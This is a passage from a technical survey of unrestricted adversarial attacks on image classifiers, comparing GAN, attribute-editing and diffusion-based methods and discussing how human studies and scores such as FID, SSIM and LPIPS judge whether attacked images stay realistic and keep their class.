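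The same images also fooled two commercial services without any queries during the attack. Qiu and colleagues made the images against their own network and required a closer match than the services did. The success rate was 67.7% on Face++ and 36.5% on AliYun, compared with 56.1% and 30.0% for the best pixel attack. Applying the StarGAN edit and then adding an ordinary pixel perturbation reached only 47.5% and 20.0%, so the feature blend itself seems to improve transfer. Participants in a user study judged which of two faces looked more reasonable, but not whether the edited face still looked like the original person.

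The method also works on street scenes, where the edited attribute is a map of object positions. In one example, Qiu and colleagues inserted a car next to a pedestrian, and the system that labels each part of the scene then missed the pedestrian. The true label is easier to judge here because the pedestrian is still visible. For street scenes, they report only individual examples, without a success rate.

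### Changing colour and texture

Attribute editors need labelled attributes, so they are mostly limited to faces. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) instead change the colour or texture of ordinary ImageNet photographs to make them adversarial.

The colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues keeps a photograph's lightness and uses a pretrained network to recolour it. The network takes hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions. The attack keeps the network fixed and optimizes the hints and their positions so that the recoloured image receives the target label. When they changed the network's parameters instead, the attack was easier but the colours were unrealistic. In one such case, turning a grey road blue made a classifier label a clearly visible car as a tench, a kind of fish. Photographs of tench often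 contain blue, so the error shows that the classifier had associated the colour with the class.

To keep the colours believable, the attack divides the image into eight groups of similar colours and measures how uncertain the colouring network is about each. The network is less uncertain about a road, which is almost always grey, than about an umbrella, which may be almost any colour. The attack takes 50 hints from the original colours of the four groups with the least uncertainty, so most of the change falls where several colours are plausible. Too few hints allow strange colours, but too many make it hard to fool the classifier and can produce unrealistic results.

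The texture attack changes pixels directly to lower a loss with two terms, one for the target label and one for the difference in texture from a second photograph. The texture term compares correlations between feature channels in adjacent layers of a fixed network, VGG19. The best source of texture was the target-class photograph whose features were closest to those of the image under attack. Bhattad and colleagues keep the image recognizable by discouraging large changes in its texture statistics and stopping after 14 small steps. The attack has no norm limit and no separate term to preserve content.

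In white-box targeted tests on three ImageNet classifiers, the colour attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images and the texture attack on at least 97.9%. Both attacks were much less successful when transferred to other classifiers. Colour images made for a ResNet-50 fooled the other two classifiers 28.6% and 31.0% of the time, and texture images did so 24.5% and 34.8% of the time. An iterative pixel attack reached 17.3% and 13.0% against the same two classifiers.

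*Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes how colour attacks developed. The earliest, by Hosseini and Poovendran, shifted the colours of the whole image. A later one, ColorFool, recognizes parts of the scene and recolours them selectively, making the largest changes where people are least likely to notice. It finds classifier errors by trying random colours. *Natural Color Fool* instead draws from a library of colour distributions and refines the result with gradients from a substitute classifier.

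Both kinds of edit can still change the true class. Keeping the lightness preserves outlines, but colour helps distinguish some fruits and bird species. The texture attack is riskier because it adds patterns from the target class. If it adds enough feather texture to a smooth object, a person may also assign the image to the target class.

### Choosing between synthesis and editing

Synthesis gives more variety than editing because a class-conditional generator can produce any number of new digits or faces without a separate photograph for each. That variety is limited by what the GAN has learned to generate, and Bhattad and colleagues noted in 2019 that GAN attacks usually did not scale to ImageNet. Editing can start from any suitable photograph, including one of a complex scene, but it can only produce variations of that photograph that the editor is able to make.

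Editing offers more control because a tester can vary one named feature and keep the rest of the image nearly constant. In a latent search, a digit's slant, thickness and shape may all change together, which makes the cause of an error harder to identify. But even with editing, the named attribute may not be the cause, so the tester should also classify the editor's reconstruction of the original image and an edit made without optimization, as Qiu and colleagues did. If the classifier misclassifies only the optimized image, it may be robust to ordinary changes in that attribute.

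The risk that an image does not belong to its intended class depends on the task as much as on the method. With synthesis, people can label images generated from random codes to measure how often the generator produces the wrong class, but they still need to label the successful attacks because the search may select the generator's mistakes. With editing, the starting label is known, and the tester can avoid changing attributes that help define the class. For example, adding glasses is a reasonable way to test a gender classifier but a poor way to test a glasses detector, unless the expected label changes too.

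## Using a diffusion model instead of a GAN, and choosing a method

GAN attacks that generate whole images have mostly worked on digits, faces and other narrow subjects. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used diffusion models, which can generate photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, so an attacker can steer it while it forms. Papers on these attacks report high success rates and good image-quality scores. But each image takes far longer to produce than with AdvGAN, and few of the papers include tests of which class people see in the images.

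### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts by gradually destroying real images. Each step $t$ shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\beta_t$. After hundreds of steps, almost nothing but noise remains. A single formula gives the noisy image at any step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,w, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

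Here $x_0$ is the original image and $w$ is standard Gaussian noise. A network $w_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict $w$ from the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$, with squared error as its loss.

Generation runs the steps backwards. It starts from pure noise $x_T$, and each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and usually adds a little fresh noise. The network's prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image at every step:

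$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;w_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.80, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5. The noisy value is $0.8 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.94$. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the estimate is $(0.94 - 0.6 \times 0.4)/0.8 = 0.875$, which is off by 0.075. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is only 0.04, the same error in the predicted noise produces an estimate that is off by 0.49. Estimates are therefore poor early in generation, when the image is nearly all noise. This is a problem for attackers because the target model's gradient is useful only when the image is recognizable.

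### Guidance and the fooling objective

Guidance steers each denoising step towards images that meet some condition $c$. The score, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and the predicted noise supplies an estimate of it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(c \mid x_t).$$

The last term is the guidance, which a classifier's gradient can supply if $c$ is a class such as "dog". Classifier-free guidance instead compares the diffusion model's noise predictions with and without the label and amplifies the difference.

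An attack involves two classes, the class $y$ that people should see and the wrong class $y'$ that the target model $f$ should output. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, give the diffusion model the label $y$ and use the target model's error as the condition:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y,\, f(x_0)=y') \approx \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) + s_y\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p\big(f(\hat{x}_0)=y'\big).$$

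In ScoreAG, the diffusion model's term keeps the image realistic and pulls it towards class $y$. The other term steers the image towards fooling the target model, with strength $s_y$. The target model classifies an estimate of the clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, instead of the noisy image, so the attack works on an ordinary classifier without retraining it on noisy images.

Suppose the diffusion model's term would brighten a pixel by 0.03 and the fooling term would darken it by 0.01. With $s_y = 1$, the pixel brightens by 0.02. With $s_y = 4$, it darkens by 0.01 because the fooling term now outweighs the diffusion model's term. Later denoising steps can remove changes that look out of place, but few steps remain to correct a change made near the end.

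As with a latent search, many of the errors that ScoreAG finds in a good classifier may be on images that people also find ambiguous.

### Steering the image during denoising

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) runs a short PGD attack after each denoising step and starts the next step from the result. The $\ell_2$ size of each change may not exceed a fixed fraction of $\beta_t$, so the permitted change shrinks as the image becomes clearer.

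AdvDiffuser can start from noise alone or follow a photograph. For a photograph, it uses Grad-CAM, a technique that finds the regions most important to a classifier's decision, to make a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1. Each step then blends two images:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot x^{\text{attack}}_{t-1},$$

where $x^{\text{photo}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with the right amount of noise for that step. Where the mask is 1, the photograph stays as it was, so most of the change falls on the background. This helps preserve the true class, although the mask comes from the target model and could miss part of the object.

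Chen and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with Song and colleagues' class-conditional GAN on the same adversarially trained gender classifier for CelebA faces. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distributions of a network's internal features for generated and real images. A lower FID means the two distributions are more alike.

| Measure | Class-conditional GAN | AdvDiffuser |
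|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 91.1% | 99.1% |
| FID | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Seconds per image | 23.6 | 12.8 |

The success rates are probably not comparable. The GAN's 91.1% matches the figure that Song and colleagues reported after people had confirmed each image's class. Chen and colleagues describe no human labelling for AdvDiffuser, so its 99.1% appears to count every image that fooled the classifier. The FID is better evidence of an improvement, and the GAN also produced more malformed faces in the random samples that Chen and colleagues show. But the GAN dates from 2018, so a newer one might have narrowed the gap.

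On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AdvDiffuser reduced the accuracy of three adversarially trained networks to between 0.2% and 0.6%. GA-PGD, a pixel attack that enlarges its changes as needed, reduced it to between 1.0% and 5.6%. AdvDiffuser's images also stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for GA-PGD.

The CIFAR-10 results only make sense as remaining accuracies, although the paper labels them "success rates". Read that way, AdvDiffuser left three robust networks with 9.8% to 11.8% accuracy, so it caused errors on about 90% of images, somewhat below the "near 100%" in the paper's abstract.

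*AdvDiff*, which presents another diffusion attack, argues that adding PGD gradients during generation has no theoretical justification and produces unrealistic images. Its attack uses guidance instead, and also adjusts the starting noise.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) also replaces PGD with a scaled gradient of the target model's log-probability for the wrong class. It applies this gradient in the later denoising steps and can blend in a masked photograph, much as AdvDiffuser does. After finishing an image, it adds noise again, shifts that noise along the target model's gradient and repeats the process, for three rounds in all. For face recognition, it computes the gradient on the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ because the target model learned from clean images. Ordinary classifiers also learn from clean images, but for them it computes the gradient on the noisy image.

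Huang and Tang made targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and tested ten networks. The table shows attacks made against a ResNet-50 and their average success on the other nine networks. The quality scores come from a separate comparison, which leaves out AdvDiff.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Nine other networks | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.4% | 23.8% | 72.7 | 0.276 |
| Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack | 92.5% | 32.3% | 69.6 | 0.246 |
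| Natural Color Fool | 91.4% | 36.9% | 70.9 | 0.355 |
| AdvDiffuser | 91.4% | 45.6% | 45.4 | 0.137 |
| AdvDiff | 92.1% | 49.7% | – | – |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% | 44.9 | 0.124 |

All three diffusion attacks transferred better than the pixel and colour attacks, but they differed little from one another. Two unusually vulnerable MLP-Mixer networks inflate some of ScoreAdv's averages. For attacks made against VGG19, ScoreAdv averages 50.9% on the nine other networks and AdvDiff 43.7%. Without the two Mixers, the averages fall to 42.5% and 39.8%.

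Kollovieh and colleagues varied $s_y$, the strength of the guidance toward fooling the classifier, and measured classifier accuracy and image quality on CIFAR-10. With $s_y = 0$, the classifier was about as accurate on generated images as on real photographs. Raising $s_y$ to 0.125 lowered its accuracy substantially without much effect on FID. At $s_y = 1$, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, but image quality clearly declined.

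They then asked 60 people to label images and took the majority vote. The vote matched the requested class for 94% of the synthetic images made without fooling guidance, but for only 70% of those made with $s_y = 0.125$ that fooled the classifier. The study used 50 images of each kind, so the margin of error on the 70% is about 13 percentage points.

Keeping only the images that fool the classifier could explain the drop, even if the guidance didn't damage the images. Suppose 6 of every 100 images from the diffusion model are unclear, and the classifier gives 20 of the 100, including those 6, a label other than the one requested. People would then confirm the requested label for 14 of the 20, or 70%.

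*VENOM* (2025) uses text prompts for more control over the content, on the grounds that earlier attacks starting from noise often gave distorted images.

### Editing meaning instead of noise

*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff leave visible marks because they alter the noisy image itself. Early denoising steps set the overall content and later ones fill in details. Both attacks act mainly in the later steps, where gradients are more reliable, so they mostly change local detail.

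SemDiff instead edits the deepest feature map of the denoising network, which represents the image's content more compactly. It uses a form of diffusion called DDIM, whose denoising step is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;w_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise. Changing the deep features changes the predicted noise, which appears directly in the middle term and also inside $\hat{x}_0$. Between neighbouring steps, the two effects almost cancel. Dai and colleagues therefore use the edited prediction only to compute $\hat{x}_0$ and keep the original prediction in the middle term.

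For each attribute, such as smiling, a small network learns what to add to the deep features. Its training uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. If $\Delta I$ is the change in the image's representation and $\Delta T$ is the change from "face" to "smiling face", the loss is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}.$$

This term is small when the image changes in the direction the words describe. A penalty limits other changes, and a fooling term favours versions of the attribute that mislead the target model. SemDiff then optimizes the weights of several attributes together, so that each needs to change only slightly. An auxiliary classifier helps preserve the intended class.

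Dai and colleagues report higher success rates and less noticeable changes than earlier attacks on CelebA-HQ faces, AFHQ animal faces and ImageNet. But they chose attributes related to the class, such as bushy eyebrows and a strong jawline for gender classification. Their edits may therefore change the true class, as Joshi and colleagues' edits could.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses the starting noise $x_T$ as the latent code. With $\sigma_t = 0$, DDIM adds no fresh noise, so it can convert a photograph to a code and back with little change. The paper's Semantic Transformation attack adjusts the code, the diffusion model's parameters or both. The loss is lower when the target model's output changes more and when the LPIPS distance from the photograph is smaller.

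Latent Masking, their variant that needs less computation, copies part of another image's code into the photograph's code. Grad-CAM or a similar method selects the part, and the copied area grows until the target model makes an error. On faces, this may transfer enough of another person's features that people would also see the other person.

They tested both attacks on 500 CelebA-HQ faces and a network that recognizes 307 people. The comparison includes Latent-HSJA (Na and colleagues' GAN attack) and AttAttack, which edits annotated attributes. Unaltered photographs had an FID of 30.67.

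| Attack | Success | FID | Average queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | 100% | 83.5 | 1,000 | 45.9 |
| AttAttack | 71.8% | 48.9 | 147 | 49.7 |
| Adjusted code, white-box | 100% | 37.9 | 8 | 37.1 |
| Adjusted code, black-box | 59.2% | 115.0 | 43 | 206.1 |
| Adjusted model, white-box | 99.2% | 36.6 | 5 | 30.8 |
| Adjusted model, black-box | 100% | 96.9 | 12 | 66.6 |
| Latent Masking with Grad-CAM | 98.8–99.2% | 64.4–65.8 | 15 | 18.9–21.0 |

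The diffusion attack did better in the white-box results, but Latent-HSJA uses only predicted labels. When the diffusion attack took its gradients from a substitute network, its FID was worse than Latent-HSJA's, though it needed far fewer queries. Without white-box access, the choice is therefore between better image quality and fewer queries. FID also doesn't measure whether a face still looks like the same person.

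### Keeping close to a photograph

A reconstruction constraint keeps the generated image close to a particular photograph, whose label the tester already knows. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) treats adversarial examples as samples from the product of two distributions, one that favours images that fool the classifier and one that favours images near the original. A squared $\ell_2$ penalty corresponds to making the second distribution a Gaussian centred on the original image.

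Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *DiffAdvMAP*, also use the distribution of real images that a diffusion model has learned. In outline, the attack looks for images that are probable under

$$p(x \mid \text{fools } f,\ \text{matches the reference}) \;\propto\; p(x)\;p(\text{fools } f \mid x)\;p(\text{matches the reference} \mid x),$$

assuming that the two conditions are independent given $x$. The diffusion model supplies $p(x)$, which favours realistic images. The reconstruction constraint can vary with the attack, so one framework covers several tasks that earlier methods handled separately. Pan and colleagues report a better trade-off between image quality, flexibility and transfer on ImageNet than earlier unrestricted attacks.

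ScoreAG's editing mode applies such a constraint by adding a guidance term with strength $s_x$. The term lowers $\|x^* - \hat{x}_0\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the photograph $x^*$ and the current estimate $\hat{x}_0$. In one CIFAR-10 test, raising $s_x$ from 16 to 64 reduced the median $\ell_2$ distance from 1.12 to 0.43, while the classifier's accuracy rose only from 0.10% to 0.34%. The attack therefore stayed much closer to the photograph and fooled the classifier almost as often.

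People found these edits easier to classify than new images. In the same human study, the majority vote matched the original class for 94% of 50 edited photographs, while the classifier got only 2% right. The average $\ell_2$ distance was 0.68, well below the median of 1.12 that Kollovieh and colleagues report elsewhere for the same settings, so these edits may have been milder than usual.

One ImageNet edit shows why a distance limit would miss some of these errors. ScoreAG removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier then labelled the shark a hammerhead. The edit changed some pixels by as much as 188/255, but the animal was still clearly a tiger shark.

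ScoreAG's edits reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks to between 38.5% and 47.7%. A strong targeted form of PGD reduced accuracy to between 68.0% and 71.8% under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, and to about 84% to 85% under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. ScoreAG had no such limits, so the figures are not directly comparable.

A more informative comparison is with LPA, another unrestricted attack, which follows gradients in pixel space and limits perceptual distance instead of a norm. LPA reduced the accuracy of two robust ImageNet networks to 1.6% and 8.8%, while ScoreAG reduced it to 2.5% and 4.1%. So a tester who only wants to cause errors may not need a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, though, LPA's images were nearly six times as far from the originals as ScoreAG's, as measured by LPIPS.

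### What diffusion improves and what it costs

Diffusion's clearest advantage is with complex photographs. AdvDiffuser, ScoreAG and ScoreAdv all work on ImageNet, where Dai and colleagues describe GAN attacks as low in quality. But none of the ImageNet comparisons above includes a GAN attack. The two direct comparisons use face images, where GANs already worked fairly well, and their GAN attacks are older than the diffusion methods. The evidence supports using these newer generators, but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from diffusion itself.

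Adversarial images made with diffusion models also seem to transfer well to other networks. ScoreAdv's results support this, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) claims the best transfer so far against ordinary and defended models, with little visible change to the image.

The main drawback of using a diffusion model is the amount of computation. AdvGAN needs one pass through its generator for each image. ScoreAdv uses 1,000 denoising steps in each of three rounds, and classifier-free guidance needs two noise predictions per step, for a total of 6,000 passes. AdvDiffuser uses 400 steps on ImageNet with up to 25 PGD updates in each, so an image can require 10,000 gradients from the target model.

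Kollovieh and colleagues timed several attacks, running each on an A100 GPU. The table gives the average time per ImageNet image. DiffAttack and ACA both use latent diffusion, which denoises a compressed representation of the image instead of the full image.

| Process | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| PGD, adaptive version | 0.40 |
| LPA | 0.96 |
| Ordinary image from ScoreAG's diffusion model | 15.00 |
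| DiffAttack | 19.14 |
| ScoreAG | 79.34 |
| ACA | 188.80 |

Computing gradients makes ScoreAG about five times slower than ordinary generation, and attacking 10,000 images with it would take about nine days on one GPU. DiffAttack saves time by using only the last denoising steps, but on CIFAR-10 the classifier kept 14.4% accuracy under DiffAttack and 0% under ScoreAG. Kollovieh and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps DiffAttack skips.

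Searching a GAN's latent space takes many passes, as diffusion does, so diffusion is not always slower. AdvDiffuser took about half as long per face as Song and colleagues' search. Pretrained diffusion models are also widely available, so a tester can often avoid training a generator.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on access to the target model. If a tester can see only predicted labels, latent search is the most direct option. Most diffusion attacks need gradients, although the 2026 score-based attack uses the target model's outputs instead. If gradients are available, diffusion editing suits varied photographs, and attribute editing suits questions about one named feature. Class-conditional synthesis is useful when the tester needs new examples of simple classes, such as digits. A perturbation generator makes sense for very large numbers of images under a fixed norm limit.

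For most purposes, a tester should start from labelled photographs. Judging by the ScoreAG study, synthesising images would take more labelling to confirm the same number of errors.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for each image | What keeps the image plausible | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation generator | Gradients during training, or many queries to build a copy | One generator pass after training | A norm limit, helped by a discriminator | Misses errors outside the norm limit and may transfer poorly |
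| Latent search | Predicted labels are enough | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of queries | The generator's range and a short step from the starting code | Crosses into another class, or starts from a poor reconstruction |
| Class-conditional synthesis | Usually gradients | A search lasting up to tens of seconds, or one pass with AT-GAN after training | The label given to the generator, sometimes with an auxiliary classifier | Selects images in which the generator drew the wrong class |
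| Attribute editing | Gradients from the target or a substitute | A separate optimization for each photograph | The original photograph and the editing network | Changes the true class, or features other than the named one |
| Diffusion | Usually gradients from the target or a substitute | Often hundreds or thousands of network passes, taking seconds to minutes | The denoising network, often with a mask or reconstruction constraint | Leaves visible marks under strong guidance, or produces an ambiguous class |

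## Checking that the images look real and keep their class

Most of the methods in the table above can produce an image of the wrong class. Without a distance limit, the tester cannot assume that the original image's label still applies. A 3 that the classifier reads as an 8 may really have become an 8, or a smudge that belongs to no class. Neither image is an adversarial example, but both count as successes unless someone checks them.

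Testers can check whether an image looks real, whether it shows the intended class, or whether it resembles a particular original. An image can pass one of these checks and fail another. A sharp photograph of a dog looks real but has the wrong class if the tester asked for a cat. A crudely drawn 3 may look artificial but still be recognizable as a 3.

### What three human studies measured

| | Xiao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
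|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 photographs, each paired with its AdvGAN version | 20 digits, each altered to fool two classifiers | 1,000 generated images per digit for each certified classifier |
| Question | Which of the two is more realistic? | Does it look handwritten? Which version is closer to the original? | Which digit is it, if any? |
| Answers | 500, from 50 workers | 13 per question | 5 per image, decided by majority |
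| Property measured | Realism | Realism and closeness | Class |

Xiao and colleagues showed workers each pair for two seconds, then gave them unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. Workers chose the AdvGAN version 49.4% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. If the 500 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points. The altered photographs therefore looked about as real as the originals at a two-second glance, though a longer look might reveal more. The test cannot show whether the images kept their class, because an attack that replaced every cat with a real photograph of a dog would also score about 50%. This limitation hardly matters when each pixel changes by at most 0.01, but it would matter a great deal for an attack with no limit on the changes.

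In the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, participants judged that the digits made to fool the random forest looked handwritten 88% of the time, compared with 71% for those made to fool LeNet. They chose the random forest's version as closer to the original 87% of the time, and found Zhao and colleagues' changes more natural than those of FGSM in 78% of comparisons. But nobody asked them which digit the images showed, so the pilot doesn't test whether the images kept their class. A 3 that has turned into a neat 8 also looks handwritten. The pilot also has no ratings of real digits, so it is unclear how far below normal 71% is. With only 20 digits, the margin of error on the 71% could be as large as 20 points if people mostly agreed about each image.

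Song and colleagues asked workers directly for each image's class, giving them a button for every possible label and an "N/A" button for images that were malformed or belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known label. This shows that the workers understood the task and could read clear digits, but it is weaker evidence about ambiguous digits, which a search for classifier errors is likely to find. If each worker has a 60% chance of reading an unclear image as a 1, at least three of five workers will choose 1 about 68% of the time, and the image will count as confirmed even though two people in five would disagree. Requiring at least four votes would lower that chance to 34%.

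Song and colleagues tested realism separately by pairing each generated digit with a random real one and asking workers which was synthetic. The workers picked correctly 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other. If they recognized a share $d$ of the generated digits and guessed on the rest, they would be right $d + (1-d)/2$ of the time, so 76.8% implies they recognized about 54%. People could therefore often tell that a digit was generated while still reading it as the requested one. PGD images with a similar success rate were easier to spot, and workers picked them out 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

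### A confirmed success rate for the digit 1

A confirmed success rate counts only the images that the classifier gets wrong according to human labels. When Song and colleagues generated images meant to show the digit 1, their search kept only those that fooled the classifier, so without human labels the success rate would be 100%. With human labels, it falls to 48.3% for Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier and 57.3% for Kolter and Wong's, because people saw a 1 in only that share of the 1,000 images for each classifier. Both rates have a margin of error of about 3 points.

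Like Song and colleagues' overall rates, these figures are shares of the images that fooled the classifier, not of all attempts. They may also leave out some real errors. Suppose the generator draws a 7 when asked for a 1, and the classifier answers 4. The classifier is wrong, and the image is an unrestricted adversarial example under Song and colleagues' definition, but they count it as a failed attack because people did not see a 1. A tester can avoid this by comparing the classifier's answer with the label people chose, not the label the generator received.

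The 1s had the lowest confirmed rates, which an average over all ten digits hides. Leaving them out raises the average confirmed rate for Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier from 86.6% to 90.8%. The 7s had the next-lowest rates, at 80.8% and 81.4%.

### Whether people notice the changes

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, ran a larger study of six attacks that alter ImageNet photographs without a norm limit. All six targeted the same adversarially trained ResNet-50. They invited 599 people and kept the results of 346 who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

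Fazlija and colleagues point out that a small study can easily miss a difference between altered and real images, yet papers often claim that altered images look real because a test found no significant difference. They use an equivalence test instead, which assumes that the average ratings differ by more than a fixed margin, here 0.2 points, and looks for evidence against that assumption. At the usual 5% level, images pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. For AdvGAN's 500 choices, the 90% interval runs from about 45.7% to 53.1%, so AdvGAN would pass with a margin of 5 points around 50% but fail with a margin of 3.

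None of the six attacks passed.

| Attack | Success on the classifier | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
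| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

Even AdvPP, the attack that samples from a product of two distributions, missed the margin by a factor of more than five. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often, and its images were also the easiest to notice. The robust classifier may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than their own papers show, and participants knew they were looking for modified images.

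The ratings are evidence about whether people would notice an attack. Going unnoticed is a stricter requirement than keeping the class, since an image of a car on an oddly blue road may look altered but still shows a car. The study does not confirm that the images kept their class, because nobody in it said what the images showed. This is a particular concern for ACA, which often produced a new image with an abstract version of the main object.

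### Fréchet inception distance

Many papers report automatic scores instead of human ratings. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), as *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) explains, the features of the generated and real images come from the last pooling layer of Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. A Gaussian approximates the features of each set, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, and

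$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the real images, and 2.3 and 0.8 on the generated ones, the FID is $0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13$.

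The FID formula contains no class labels. If a tester asked for equal numbers of 3s and 8s and the generator drew every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, the FID would not change. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) cites evidence that matching the mix of classes in the real set can also improve (lower) FID without making any image better. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), more generation steps usually improved individual images, but FID rose with some reference datasets and fell with others.

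Studies disagree on how well such scores match human judgement. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a finding that FID underrates faces made by diffusion models, so FID comparisons of GANs and diffusion models call for caution. *GICDM* (2026) found almost no significant correlation between scores computed from Inception-v3 features and how often people confused generated and real images. By contrast, *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.7 between two Fréchet distances and human preferences. That test used 116 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, but an adversarial search may produce other flaws.

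Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance with features from a newer network, DINOv2. The rows below are in the same order as the human ratings, from most to least noticeable. The success rates determine the image counts.

| Attack | Successful images, about | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 94.7% |
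| Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 90.2% |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 88.7% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 89.1% |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 29.5% |

The Fréchet distance, which should be lower for better images, ranks the attacks in almost exactly the opposite order to people. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that objective scores cannot replace human ratings. The number of images may partly explain the reversal, because a Fréchet distance estimated from few images tends to be too high. AdvPP had the fewest images and the highest distance, while Natural Color Fool had the most images and the lowest distance. The kernel distance, whose standard estimate does not have this bias, ranks AdvPP second. But it still ranks ACA behind Natural Color Fool, so correcting for the number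 of images would not make these scores reliable.

### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares an altered image with its original in small windows. For matching windows $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows.

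A harmless shift can lower SSIM sharply. In a window four pixels wide that contains a stroke one pixel wide, each row might be 0, 1, 0, 0. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right changes each row to 0, 0, 1, 0. Both windows have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, but their covariance is −0.0625. Without the small constants in its formula, SSIM falls from 1 to −0.33. *ChatVis* (2025) notes that a multi-scale version of the index doesn't account for shifts either. SSIM can also stay high when the digit changes, because closing the two gaps that separate a 3 from an 8 affects only the nearby windows. *M3-Score* (2026) cites medical images in which SSIM missed local errors of this kind.

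LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares features from several layers of a pretrained network:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l \odot \big(\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \phi_l(x')_{hw}\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_l(x)_{hw}$ is the list of features at one position in layer $l$, which has $H_l \times W_l$ positions, and the weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of similarity. According to *M3-Score*, LPIPS matches human judgements better than SSIM does on ordinary photographs, but it inherits the biases of a network trained on ImageNet. Both measures need an original image, so neither can score a digit generated from a random code.

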